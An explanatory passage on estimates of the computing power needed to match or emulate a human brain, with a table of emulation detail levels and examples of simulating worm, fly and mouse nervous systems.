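Estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain differ widely because they assume different levels of detail. The simplest method is to count the signals passing through synapses. A brain has roughly $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations for each signal, the total is between $10^{13}$ and $10^{17}$ operations a second. Joseph Carlsmith reached this range in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, and thought $10^{15}$ was more likely than not to be enough. His estimate was for performing the brain's *tasks*, and it assumed the right software, which nobody knew how to write.

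Copying a particular brain may take far more computing power. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the requirements for several levels of detail in their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation.

| What the simulation includes | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Neurons as simple units that fire or don't | $10^{18}$ |
| Electrical activity in the separate parts of each neuron | $10^{22}$ |
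| The cells' chemistry as well | $10^{25}$ |
| The random behavior of individual molecules | $10^{43}$ |

A chip for training large AI models can do at least $10^{15}$ simple operations a second, so the 100,000 chips that Nvidia's chief executive mentioned in connection with Astra could do about $10^{20}$. That would be more than enough for the first row and about a hundredth of what the second requires. In practice a simulation would run more slowly, because the chips would spend much of their time exchanging signals. The last row is almost certainly out of reach, though even $10^{43}$ is tiny compared with the size of Block's table. Neuroscientists don't know which row is right, because they don't know how much of the detail affects what a person thinks and does.

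Work on animals suggests that knowledge of brains is scarcer than computing power. Biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986, but decades later researchers still could not reproduce everything the worm does. In 2024 researchers published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simulation that correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming, although they treated the neurons as simple, nearly identical units and left out most of the chemistry. In 2025 a team that included the Allen Institute simulated a mouse's cortex, with nearly ten million neurons, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The team used data on typical cells and connections rather than the wiring of one particular mouse.

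A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. Even a complete map of them would not be enough to simulate the brain, because a wiring diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is or how it changes with learning. Researchers have to measure these things or infer them from behavior, and a faster computer would not supply the missing data.
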